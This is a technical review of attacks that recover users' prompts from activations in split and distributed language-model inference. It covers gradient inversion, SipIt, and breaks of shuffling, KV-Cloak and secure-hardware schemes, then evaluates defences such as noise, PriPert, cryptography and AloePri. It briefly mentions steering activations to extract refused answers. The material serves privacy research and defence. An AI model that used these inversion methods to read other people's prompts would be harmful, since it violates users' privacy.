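A machine that runs only some of a model's layers for a user receives activations instead of text, but this gives the user little privacy. In experiments on open models, attackers who had the activations and the model's weights recovered most of the user's prompt, and often all of it.

### What each machine receives

In split inference, the user's device runs the first few layers and sends a server one activation for each token of the prompt. The server then computes the reply. Zheng (2023), in *Input Reconstruction Attack against Vertical Federated Large Language Models*, explains that this is appealing because the user never sends the text and the provider never hands over the complete model. But the provider still sees the reply, which can reveal much about the prompt.

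Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), which Dong and colleagues call PETAL, spreads a model over many more machines. Volunteers lend their graphics processors over the internet to run models too large for any one processor. The user's computer, the client, stores the table of token vectors and performs the output step. Each server holds several consecutive layers. The client finds a chain of servers that covers the whole model, sends its vectors through the chain, and uses the result to choose the next token. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, would need 44 servers with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory each, or 22 with compressed weights.

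The first server in the chain can read the prompt by looking up each vector it receives in a public table of token embeddings. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), a later paper on Petals, lists this as a key limitation and mentions isolated networks as an alternative. A user could also run the first layers on their own computer. The other servers would then receive only the output of those layers, and the user's privacy would depend on whether the servers could recover the prompt from it.

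A server that can reconstruct the prompt from activations can also reconstruct nearly all of the reply, because the client sends the vector of each token it chooses through the chain so that the model can produce the next one.

### Why deep layers seemed safe

According to Dong and colleagues, researchers traditionally considered activations irreversible, especially in deep layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, and later layers represent more abstract features, so the prompt's exact wording seemed likely to be lost.

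Early attacks appeared to confirm this. One method, designed for older and smaller models, gave every token in the vocabulary an adjustable score at each position of the prompt, then searched for scores that reproduced the observed activations. When Dong and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 7B, it recovered none of the prompt's tokens, even from layer 2.

Zheng explains that this approach fails because a vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while each token's vector has only a few thousand numbers. So infinitely many blends of tokens produce the same vector, and almost none of them correspond to a single real token. Zheng instead searched for the vectors first, then identified the tokens. On ChatGLM-6B, an open Chinese model, this recovered nearly all tokens from layer 10. From layer 20, accuracy fell to about 30% for inputs of around 1,000 tokens. But Zheng stopped each search after 1,000 steps,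 so the lower accuracy may only mean that deeper layers take longer to invert.

### Searching for a matching input

Most later attacks use the same two steps. Let H be the activations that the attacker observed and f the layers that produced them. The attacker looks for a list of input vectors E, one for each token, that minimises

‖f(E) − H‖²

The attacker starts with arbitrary vectors, runs them through the layers and measures how far the result is from H. The gradient of this distance shows how to change each vector slightly to reduce it, and the attacker repeats the process thousands of times. This works because vectors, unlike tokens, can change gradually. The attacker needs the weights of every layer in f.

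In the second step, the attacker replaces each vector in E with the token whose entry in the model's table is closest to it. Each vector belongs to a position in the prompt, so the tokens come out in order. Many errors arise in this step. In one reconstruction by Dong and colleagues, the vector recovered for the word "friend" was closest to "boyfriend", and "friend" was only the third closest token.

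### Results from early and late layers

Dong and colleagues tested attacks on six open models: four versions of Llama, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. For attackers who have the weights, they developed two forms of the search. The direct form changes the input vectors freely and works well in early layers, but by layer 8 the gradients reached about 10¹² and made the search unstable. The second form builds each input vector from a fixed set of directions and limits how much of each it can use, which keeps the gradients manageable in deeper layers.

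The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The token-match score, F1, combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the attack recovers, and a perfect score is 100. The last row shows results for an earlier attack that uses only the model's replies.

| Source of information | Form of search | Token match (F1) | Prompts recovered exactly |
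|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | Direct | 88 | 53% |
| Layer 8 | Direct | 88 | 6% |
| Layer 8 | Fixed directions | 83 | 48% |
| Layer 16 | Fixed directions | 69 | 32% |
| Layer 24 | Fixed directions | 75 | 27% |
| Layer 32 | Fixed directions | 56 | 4% |
| Replies only | – | 76 | 16% |

Exact recovery was harder at deeper layers but still possible. The token-match score was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, which is unexpected if each layer simply destroys more of the prompt. Dong and colleagues suspect that the search behaves differently at the two depths.

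For short prompts, though, activations from the later layers revealed little more than the replies did. The reply-based attack matched as many tokens as the attack on layer 24, although it recovered fewer prompts exactly. A server that sees the replies could learn much of a short prompt without inverting activations.

The attack on activations outperforms the reply-based attack by much more when prompts are long. When the prompt was a 384-token account of a family dispute, the reply-based attack produced a single unrelated question about coping with tension. The attack on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B recovered nearly all of the text, with some wrong words and stray symbols.

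The longest prompt in the study was a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens. From the same layer, halfway through the model, the attack reached a token-match score of 86.88. If the errors fell evenly on both parts of the score, about 540 tokens were missing or wrong. The recovered text would still be more than enough to expose someone's medical history, though an attacker couldn't rely on any particular dosage or date. With the best settings, the average score for the longest medical and mental-health prompts was about 97, but none of these reconstructions was exact.

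The attack recovered more from other models. From the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it recovered 50% to 64% of long programming prompts exactly, depending on the dataset. The researchers suspect that extra terms in Qwen's attention calculation make its activations easier to invert, but they did not test this directly. With the same settings, the attack had a higher token-match score on mental-health prompts for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B than for Llama 3 8B (88 compared with 79), although it took seven times as long and needed ten times as much memory.

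### ActInv and the choice of split layer

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simpler attack can be more accurate. The attack, ActInv, searches for all the input vectors at once and converts them to tokens only at the end. It was tested on general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical questions averaging 112. On both sets, more than 99% of the reconstructed tokens were correct for each of six Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. For four Falcon3 models, 96% to 99% were correct.

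All of these results come from a split after the fifth layer. The Qwen3 models have 28 to 48 layers, so this is early in all of them. The 99% figure is therefore evidence about devices that run only a small part of the model, not about servers that receive activations from the middle or final layers.

Fan and colleagues did vary the depth, but only between two and seven layers and only on the smallest Qwen3 model. They also set half of the numbers in each activation to zero, because the attack was otherwise too accurate to show differences. From two layers to seven, precision fell from 99.8% to 78% on the general questions and from 99.9% to 87% on the medical questions. Greater depth clearly reduced precision when half of the numbers were missing, but the experiment doesn't show how much depth alone would reduce it.

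*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence from a much deeper split. It divides Llama-65B evenly among four participants, so the last one receives activations that have already passed through three-quarters of the layers. After the usual search, the attack tries several likely tokens at each position, runs them through the layers to see which best reproduces the observed activations, and uses a language model to favour readable text. It recovered 88.4% of tokens on one dataset, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method, so the earlier failures at depth were due more to the methods than to lost information.

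The attacks also need little compute. ActInv took about seven minutes per general question on Qwen3-8B, using a single consumer graphics card. On the same model, after a five-layer split, its precision and recall (the share of original tokens recovered) averaged 99.5%, compared with 98.5% for the attack by Qu and colleagues and 88.3% for the fixed-directions attack by Dong and colleagues.

### The proof that activations identify the prompt

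Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost never match those of any prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations, even in the final state of the last token.

The proof treats the model's weights as the variable. Take any two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s, θ) be the last token's final state when the weights are θ. The squared distance between the two states is

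D(θ) = ‖r(s, θ) − r(s′, θ)‖²

If the model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), then D is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by showing how to choose weights that give the two prompts different states. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution then have zero probability of falling in that set. A training step can't flatten a region of possible weights onto a set with no volume, so training doesn't give the two prompts the same state either. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

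The words "almost surely" therefore refer to the random draw of the initial weights. The proof also assumes a finite number of training steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could still build a model with collisions by giving two tokens the same vector. The proof doesn't cover the rounding that all computers do, so Nikolaou and colleagues tested this case by comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts on six models. They found no collisions, and heavily rounded versions of several models had none either.

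In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair of final-token states was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, so later layers did not bring the prompts' states closer together, at least in absolute terms. States usually grow in magnitude from layer to layer, which accounts for some of the increase.

### Why uniqueness does not make inversion easy

Only one prompt fits the activations, but an attacker still needs a way to find it. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, far too many to try.

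Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called SipIt, which uses the fact that each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker tries tokens until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and does the same for the second state, and so on. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials. SipIt also uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On the smallest GPT-2 model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens perfectly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. On a heavily rounded Llama 3.1 8B, SipIt took about nine minutes to recover a ten-token prompt, again without errors.

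SipIt needs the model's weights and the state of every token at the chosen layer. According to the proof, the last token's state alone still identifies the whole prompt, but an attacker who has only that state has no earlier states to check the first guesses against. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

Noise is a separate problem. For SipIt to be certain of the right token, the error in the observed state must be smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates:

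‖error‖ < Δ/2

where Δ is that distance. Suppose the states for two candidate tokens are 0.1 apart. An error of 0.06 in the wrong direction leaves the observed state 0.06 from the true candidate and 0.04 from the false one, so the attacker picks the wrong token. The proof guarantees only that Δ is greater than zero, and a gap of one-billionth would satisfy it.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, show that even without noise, a limited search can miss prompts that the hidden states fully determine. They inverted final-layer states from GPT-2 with a method that searches for each token's vector before checking any real tokens. At first it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the number of search steps and checking up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%, but took about 28 seconds per token. In a comparison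 on 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them and took less than a second per token.

The attack recovered content words almost perfectly. Most of its errors involved common function words such as "the", whose vectors lie close together. An attacker can usually guess these words, but not a missing name.

The attacker can also detect a wrong reconstruction by running it through the model and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, a correct prompt reproduced the observed states almost exactly, while a wrong token increased the total error by about ten orders of magnitude. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, offer no such direct test of whether a detail is true.

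Nikolaou and colleagues argue that any system that stores or transmits hidden states should have the same legal duties as one that handles the prompts. This is reasonable for a system that keeps every token's state, since several methods can turn those states back into text. The practical case is weaker for a system that keeps only the last token's state.

### Attackers without the weights

An attacker who doesn't know the earlier layers can't search for the prompt by running candidates through them. The attacker can instead collect prompts paired with their activations and train a separate model to predict the prompt from the activations.

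Dong and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, using an older translation model called T5. When the training examples resembled the victim's prompts, which averaged 26 tokens, the attack reached a token-match score of 97 and recovered 61% of the prompts exactly, better than their own attacks that used the model's weights. On medical prompts of around 1,000 tokens, the score was about 82. The attack did poorly on programming prompts because the roughly 9,500 general-purpose examples used to train it for long prompts contained little similar text. It also sometimes left out whole sentences, which makes it less reliable than an attack that examines every position.

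An attacker may also recognise that a private model is a modified version of a public one, train the public model to imitate the private model's activations, and use the imitation for the search. This worked much less well. For a medical version of Llama 3, the best token-match score was 43 on mental-health prompts. Small differences between the two models led the search to the wrong tokens.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, found a simpler way to use examples. They noticed that the state at each position depends mostly on the token at that position. When they changed "dog" to "cat" in "Look at the dog sitting on the floor", the state at that word changed a lot, while the states of the following words hardly changed. An attacker can therefore train a small classifier to identify the token from each state separately,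 so a mistake on one word doesn't affect the next.

They tested this on a local network modelled on Petals, with four models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. The attacker ran some of the layers and could also send prompts through the network as an ordinary user, but did not know the other machines' weights. The researchers considered three attackers:

- With unlimited queries and text similar to the victim's, the attacker recovered more than 90% of tokens at every layer tested.
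- With unlimited queries but a different kind of text, the attacker added random sequences to cover missing tokens. Accuracy was again above 90% in most settings. On prompts containing names, dates and other personal details, it fell from 92–97% at layer 2 to 81–84% at the end of the three GPT-style models.
- With few queries and no sample text, the attacker recovered more than half of the tokens in early layers, but accuracy was low in later ones.

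Deeper layers protected users mainly from the third attacker. States for the same token cluster tightly in early layers and spread out in later ones, so an attacker with only one example of each token soon mistakes one token for another. A classifier trained on more examples can still tell the tokens apart.

On the prompts with personal details, an attack that used only the model's output recovered 21% to 39% of tokens from the same three models. The gap is larger than the one Dong and colleagues found for short prompts, possibly because Luo and colleagues trained the attacks on Wikipedia text, which was very different from the target prompts.

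Anyone can download the model weights used on Petals, so an attacker there doesn't need a method that works without them. These results matter more for outside auditors and for networks that run a private or modified model.

### Facts left in recurrent state

An ordinary transformer stores separate numbers for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the conversation. Some newer models, called hybrid models, replace these in some layers with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that every new token updates. The same numbers hold information from many tokens, so no part of the block corresponds to a particular token.

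In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (November 2026), Fu, Liu and colleagues tested whether someone who sees a small part of this block can learn private facts. They wrote histories for invented people, each with one of four private conditions and one of four rules for how the model should respond. They trained a classifier to predict both from 8,192 randomly chosen numbers, about 0.15% of the recurrent state of a small IBM Granite model. In two runs, the classifier identified the condition of new people 69% and 83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified the response rule every time.

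The leak is less surprising than the 0.15% figure suggests. The state contains about 5.5 million numbers, so 0.15% of it is still 8,192 numbers, twice the length of a single token's activation in Llama 3 8B. A more striking result is that 32 numbers, selected on the training data, were enough to identify the condition 75% of the time.

The facts could also still be recovered after the conversation had moved on. On Qwen3.5-2B, the researchers trained a classifier at the start of a conversation and applied it again after 24 further turns about public matters. It still identified the private condition 42% of the time, compared with 21% in matched conversations where they had replaced that condition. Deleting a fact from the visible conversation therefore doesn't remove it from a state that the service keeps using.

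An observer could learn something about users without reading the model's activations. Fu and colleagues measured the power use of a shared graphics processor while the model answered public requests, and used the measurements to estimate users' ages with an average error of 9.6 years. Always guessing the median age gave an error of 11.3 years, so the power use revealed a small amount of information about age.

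The classifier in these experiments only chose among four conditions and did not reconstruct any text. The attacker had to know the options and have labelled examples of each. This method is closer to a linear probe than to an inversion attack. An insurer could use it to learn which of several illnesses a customer had mentioned, but not what else the customer wrote.

### When a machine could learn what the model withholds

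Inversion searches only for the input that produced the activations, so it recovers the user's prompt but not knowledge that the model withholds, such as a refused answer or a deleted fact. A model with no dangerous knowledge would leak its users' prompts just as readily.

A participating machine could sometimes learn more than the prompt from the same activations. Suppose that a network runs a version of GPT-J from which the developer has edited out a fact, and a user asks about that fact. A server that receives states from layers 17 to 21 could apply the logit lens to them if it had the output matrix. Patil and colleagues found that the deleted answer was often among 20 candidates from those layers. The server's operator would have to wait for a user to ask the right question, or join the network as a user too, as Luo and colleagues assume.

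A long answer that the model refuses to give is harder to obtain, since the model may never work out the later steps if it refuses in the first sentence. To get the answer, the server would have to make the model comply by changing the activations it passes on, for example by adding a steering vector. Qu and colleagues mention such tampering as a threat to users, but they and the other researchers studied attackers who only observe.

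Running a Petals server gives an attacker access to other people's prompts, but if the weights are public, it gives almost no new access to the model's knowledge, because anyone can download the model and inspect every layer. Someone without the hardware for a very large model could benefit from the network's computing power, but they could get this as an ordinary user. Borzunov and colleagues designed Petals to show users the hidden states and let them insert their own modules between layers.

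With a private model, what someone can extract depends on which part of the model they run. In ordinary split inference, the company that owns the model also owns the server, and it already has all of the model's knowledge. The user's device has the first few layers, where lenses rarely show a finished answer, and it usually lacks the output matrix. Qu and colleagues consider private models unsuitable for volunteer networks because the participants must hold parts of the weights.

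An open model with private fine-tuning is the most plausible exception. Qu and colleagues describe a user who adapts a public model with a small set of extra weights and gives each participant only the weights for its own layers. Each participant knows the original model, including its output matrix, but not the extra weights for the other layers. If the fine-tuning taught the model a confidential fact, a participant might be able to read it from the activations, as researchers did with the Taboo models. The participant could not get that fact by downloading the public model. Qu and colleagues tested only prompt recovery in this arrangement, and their attack identified 85.4% of the tokens.

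## Noise, shuffling, encryption and secure hardware for activations

A user's device can disguise activations before sending them, encrypt them, or send them only to hardware designed to hide them from the hardware's owner. Only the cryptographic methods come with a proof that they reveal nothing about the prompt to the receiving machines, and they take minutes to produce a single token. The faster methods rely either on trust in a chip manufacturer or on attackers not having found a better technique.

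All of these methods protect the user's prompt, not the model's knowledge, which the model's operator can still read with other prompts.

### Noise and compression

The defence that takes the least compute is to add noise to the activations. But the server's layers need much of the same information that an attacker needs, so the noise has to be strong enough to prevent the attacker from reconstructing the input and weak enough to keep the model's answer usable.

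Dong and colleagues looked for such a noise level in Llama 3 8B. They used their trained translation model to attack the activations after layer 16 and measured answer quality with MMLU, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | What it changes | MMLU accuracy | Recovery of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits | Slightly lower at 4 bits | Almost unchanged |
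| Dropout of 70% or more | Sets random numbers in the activation to zero | Close to guessing | Similarity in meaning still above 70 out of 100 |
| Embedding noise of 0.01 | Adds random noise to the token vectors | Below 40% | Almost unchanged |
| Embedding noise of 0.05 or more | Adds random noise to the token vectors | Close to guessing | Attack fails |

They also tried differential privacy, which adds noise in order to meet a formal guarantee. For any two prompts x and x′ and any activation y that the attacker might observe, the guarantee is

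P(y | x) ≤ e^ε P(y | x′)

If ε is close to zero, the activation gives almost no evidence for one prompt over another. At ε = 5,000, the model lost only a little accuracy, but the trained attack worked as well as before. e^5000 has more than 2,000 digits, so the guarantee provides practically no protection at that setting. As the noise increased, the model became nearly useless before the attack stopped working.

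The same noise did defeat the attack that searches for the prompt using the model's weights, even at the lowest noise level tested. A developer who tested against only that attack would have concluded that the defence worked.

Replacing sensitive words in the prompt also works poorly. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, SANTEXT, on Qwen2.5 14B. SANTEXT lowered MMLU accuracy from 82% to 51% and still left 63% of the tokens readable.

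### PriPert and the direction of the noise

Random noise is inefficient because some errors in an activation barely affect the attacker's reconstruction of the input. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and multiplies the second by 0.1. An attacker who reverses the layer halves any error in the first output but multiplies any error in the second by ten, so a defender should add noise to the second.

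PriPert, a defence that Fan and colleagues designed after their ActInv attack, applies this idea to all the layers on the user's device. The version they recommend estimates which changes would most mislead an attacker, then sets a chosen share of the activation's numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

They tested PriPert on Qwen3-30B with general questions and the model split after the fifth layer. When ordinary compression set the smallest half of the numbers to zero, 97% of the tokens that ActInv reconstructed were correct, compared with 48% when PriPert removed the same share. GPT-4o rated the answers for accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 4, and they averaged 2.73 with PriPert and 1.95 with ordinary compression.

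The protection still lowers answer quality considerably. When PriPert removed a tenth of the numbers, the answers scored 3.75 on average, and 93% of the reconstructed tokens were correct. When it removed nine tenths, the average score fell to 2.17, and 19% of the reconstructed tokens were correct. The comparison gives no score for undefended answers, so the full loss is unknown.

PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with about one second for the simpler defences. Protecting only privacy-sensitive words cut PriPert's time to 1.16 seconds, but the researchers used GPT-5 to find those words, and a user who did the same would have to send their private prompt to another company.

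An attacker who knows that PriPert replaces some activation values with zeros would ignore those zeros when comparing activations. Fan and colleagues did not design a new attack against PriPert. They argue, wrongly, that ActInv already handles the zeros because it compares activations by the angle between them. If the true activation is (3, 4) and PriPert sends (3, 0), the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.6, so ActInv will score a false candidate that produces (3, 0) higher than the true prompt. An attacker who compared only the first number would find that the true prompt matches exactly.

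PriPert also reduced the success of three earlier attacks, but the researchers did not test it against SipIt, which tries real tokens one at a time. A version of SipIt that compared only the numbers that PriPert leaves unchanged might recover the whole prompt.

The paper offers a proof that enough noise makes it impossible to find the true token by choosing the nearest one, but the proof treats a minimum distance as a maximum. Suppose the true token is at 0 on a line and the nearest other token is at 1. An error of 0.6 meets the proof's condition, but if it moves the estimate to −0.6, the true token is still the nearest. The evidence that PriPert protects tokens therefore comes only from the attacks tried so far, which don't include an obvious one.

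### Encrypted and secret-shared computation

Cryptography allows machines to compute with numbers they can't read. In secret sharing, the user's device splits every number into random-looking pieces. To hide a 7, for example, it could send 20 to one machine and −13 to another. To add two hidden numbers, each machine adds the pieces it holds. Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so a single piece reveals nothing. Secret sharing is a form of multi-party computation, which *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes as a way for parties who may distrust one another to compute a result together while keeping their data private.

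Homomorphic encryption can work with a single server. The user encrypts the numbers so that the server can add and multiply them without decrypting them, and only the user can decrypt the result.

These methods handle additions and multiplications well, but a transformer also needs steps such as softmax and normalization, which are much harder to compute on hidden numbers. Most systems approximate these steps, which can reduce accuracy and is still slow.

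Lin and colleagues report that BumbleBee, which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, takes about eight minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take more than 13 hours. Puma, a secret-sharing system from 2023, runs inference with the same model in five minutes, according to its paper's title.

Protection also slows smaller models. In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million parameters, on a 128-token prompt. This took 0.09 seconds without protection and 34 seconds with Puma, which sent 10.8 gigabytes between the machines.

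The security proof for secret sharing assumes that the machines do not pool their pieces. If the companies that run them cooperate, they can add 20 to −13 and recover the original value, 7.

### Why shuffled activations looked safe

Several groups tried to speed up cryptographic inference by revealing the true numbers in a random order for the difficult steps. *PermLLM* (2024) does this for attention scores, among other values. If a model has h attention components per layer and the prompt has n tokens, the number of possible orders is

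h! (n!)^h

With 32 components, the first factor alone exceeds 2^117, or about 10^35, which is too many orderings to try. *PermLLM* acknowledges that this does not prove information-theoretic security.

The papers on two other systems, STIP and Centaur, added the statistical argument that a shuffled activation is on average less correlated with the original than a single random weighted sum of the original's values would be. They concluded that the shuffled version reveals very little.

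But an attacker can identify tokens without finding the order, even when correlation is low. A model's vocabulary is a finite list, so the attacker only has to tell its entries apart. Even one number is enough if every token produces a different value.

### How *Hidden No More* recovered the prompts

Thomas and colleagues exploited this in *Hidden No More* (2025) and gave the details in a preprint, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). Like SipIt, their attack runs candidate tokens through the model and looks for one that reproduces the observed state. If the values within a state have been shuffled, the attack sorts the values in both the observed state and the candidate's state before comparing them. For example, an observed state of (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and a candidate's state of (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8).

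Shuffling the order of the tokens' states doesn't protect the prompt much either. Only one state depends on the first token alone, and the attacker can find it by trying one-token prompts until one produces a matching state. The attacker then keeps that token, tries second tokens until another state matches, and continues until every state is matched.

The researchers applied both kinds of shuffle to 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. Across six layers, the attack perfectly recovered at least 99% of the prompts from Gemma 2 2B and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama 3.1 8B. The attack first tried the tokens that a language model predicted were likely, which reduced the search to about 100 candidates per token and the time to about two minutes per prompt.

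Under STIP and Centaur, the server holds shuffled weights, which are enough to run candidates through the earlier layers, but it does not receive the table of token vectors. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models reuse this table as the output matrix, which the server does hold. If a model does not reuse the table, the server could build up a list of vectors from the requests it receives.

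Their conclusion that the attack breaks *PermLLM* needs qualifying, because *PermLLM* reveals the shuffled numbers to the user, who already knows the prompt, and not to the company that provides the model. The attack refutes the argument that shuffling hides a prompt, but the user loses no privacy unless someone else receives those numbers. The researchers also did not break a shuffle that can move any number to any place in any token's state.

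Combining shuffling with a little noise was more promising. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, each from the layer where the attack did best. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original text appears in the same order in the reconstruction, and a perfect copy scores 1.

| Defence | Not shuffled | Both shuffles | Model performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Embedding noise of 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101% |
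| Embedding noise of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 103% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92% |

Noise of 0.01 didn't measurably reduce performance here, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score to below 40% in tests by Dong and colleagues, possibly because the two models' token vectors differ in scale. A developer therefore can't copy a noise setting from one model to another. Thomas and colleagues warn that an improved attack might also defeat the combination.

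### Cascade

Their proposed replacement, Cascade, withholds some of the states from each machine instead of disguising them. It divides the prompt into short runs of consecutive tokens and distributes them among several machines. Most of a layer's computation applies to one token at a time, so each machine can process its share of the tokens alone. Additional machines compute attention between the shares, and the combined results give exactly the same answer as the ordinary model.

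The gaps between runs are meant to stop the token-by-token attack. A machine that has the states for tokens 2 and 7, but none between them, must guess tokens 3 to 7 together. Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 10^27 combinations, which would take more than 30 billion years to check at a billion per second.

That figure assumes an attacker who guesses blindly. In the researchers' own attack, a language model reduced the search to about 100 candidates per token. If the same reduction held for every token in the gap, five tokens would take about 100^5, or 10 billion, tries. That is still a lot of computation, but some attackers could do it, so the gaps may have to be much wider than the first calculation implies.

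Thomas and colleagues also trained a model to fill the gaps from first-layer states. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.22 when the prompt was split into eight shares in runs of eight tokens, compared with 0.70 for four shares and single tokens. But each machine can read its own tokens directly, and eight consecutive tokens can easily contain a full name or a diagnosis. If the machines pooled their shares, they would have the whole prompt.

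With eight shares on 18 machines, Cascade ran BERT-Base in 0.74 seconds. It took about eight times as long as the unprotected model but was 46 times as fast as Puma. Thomas and colleagues state that Cascade lacks the provable security that cryptography offers.

### Shuffling stored activations

Services often store the keys and values that a model computes for earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. KV-Cloak protects blocks of this stored data by turning a block V into

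C = SP(VM + A)

S and M are secret matrices, P is a new random shuffle for each block, and A is a marker in one row that lets the service undo the shuffle. A block of 16 tokens has about 20 trillion possible orders.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, got around this by sending prompts that repeat a single token. The rows of V are then identical, so the shuffle changes only the position of the marker, which leaves 16 possible results for a block of 16 tokens. Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated data and exposes the secrets, which KV-Cloak reuses for other people's prompts.

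On 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in each block, but not the tokens' order. A language model could then restore much of the meaning. In a test with 100 invented passwords, card numbers and similar secrets, the attacker picked the right value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

The attacker must be able to read the stored blocks and submit prompts that the service processes under the same secrets as the victim's. Changing the secrets between users would therefore block this attack. Yi and colleagues recommend replacing the shuffle with ordinary authenticated encryption. This is practical for stored data because the service can decrypt it before computing on it.

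### Covariant obfuscation

AloePri, the 2026 scheme by Lin and colleagues, disguises the model together with the prompt. The user's computer secretly renumbers the vocabulary, so that the token for "cat" might take the number that normally belongs to "tax". It then alters the model's weights to match. If x is a state, W a weight matrix and K a secret matrix with an inverse, the server receives xK and K⁻¹W, and computes

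(xK)(K⁻¹W) = xW

so the disguise cancels out. AloePri also adds noise to the weights, because otherwise the server could match the disguised token vectors to the public ones. The server returns renumbered tokens, which the user translates back, so the scheme hides the reply as well as the prompt.

This arrangement is nearly as fast as ordinary inference and runs on existing hardware. But the user needs a copy of the weights to disguise them, so the arrangement doesn't suit a company that keeps its model private. The server must also hold a separately altered model for each user who wants a separate secret.

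The paper's headline claim of less than 5% recovery comes from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters. An attack that tries to match the disguised weights with the originals recovered 4.8% of tokens from that model, and disguising the weights lowered its accuracy on five benchmarks by at most 3 percentage points. The same attack recovered more tokens from smaller models, 20% from Qwen3-32B and 25% from Qwen3-14B. It identified less than 3% of personal details in every model tested.

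Renumbering the vocabulary also doesn't change how often each token appears, just as a simple substitution cipher doesn't change letter frequencies. When the attacker had similar medical text for comparison, the right token was among 100 candidates 16.5% of the time.

These attackers knew how the scheme worked, which makes the tests stronger than those of PriPert. But none of the seven attacks covered a server that could insert text of its choice into the user's prompts, for instance through a web page the user asks the model to summarise. The KV-Cloak attack shows why this matters for a scheme that reuses its secret. Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on leakage, but without extra random changes to the prompt, that limit grows with the size of the vocabulary and may be too loose to be reassuring.

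### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the area's memory and signs a statement identifying the software running there, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user's device checks this statement, called an attestation, before sending anything. The model works with ordinary numbers inside the protected area, so it doesn't need the slow cryptographic versions of softmax and normalization.

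Lin and colleagues report that PipeLLM, which runs models on graphics processors with such protection, keeps the additional loss of throughput below 20% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. This protection needs recent hardware, which many data-centre machines and most volunteers' computers lack. Dong and colleagues recommend the approach as one that services can adopt immediately, using protected modes on AMD processors and Nvidia's H100.

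The user has to trust the manufacturer's design and keys, and anyone who can physically reach the machine. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected modes of recent Intel and AMD server processors. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. Because the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, they could use the repetitions to extract attestation keys. An operator with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass for a secure one, including in Nvidia's system for graphics processors. *Battering RAM*, also from 2025, attacked older Intel and AMD systems with a $50 device that redirects memory accesses.

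Both attacks require physical access, which Intel and AMD exclude from the threats their products are meant to withstand. Assuming that attackers lack such access may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but it is a poor assumption for a network like Petals, where volunteers keep the machines at home.

A device can also leak information through physical signals that memory encryption does not hide. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) infers a 2,048-number hidden state from such signals and trains a translation model to reconstruct the prompt's meaning from that one state. The experiment shows that running a model locally, without sending activations anywhere, doesn't guarantee privacy from someone nearby, though it does not show an attack on secure hardware.

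### Proof, trust and untested attacks

| Method | What the protection rests on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption | Mathematical proof, under stated assumptions | Minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer and control of physical access | Less than 20% of throughput with PipeLLM, and recent chips |
| AloePri | Attacks tried so far, plus a loose proven limit | Usually under 3 points of accuracy, and a separate model for each secret |
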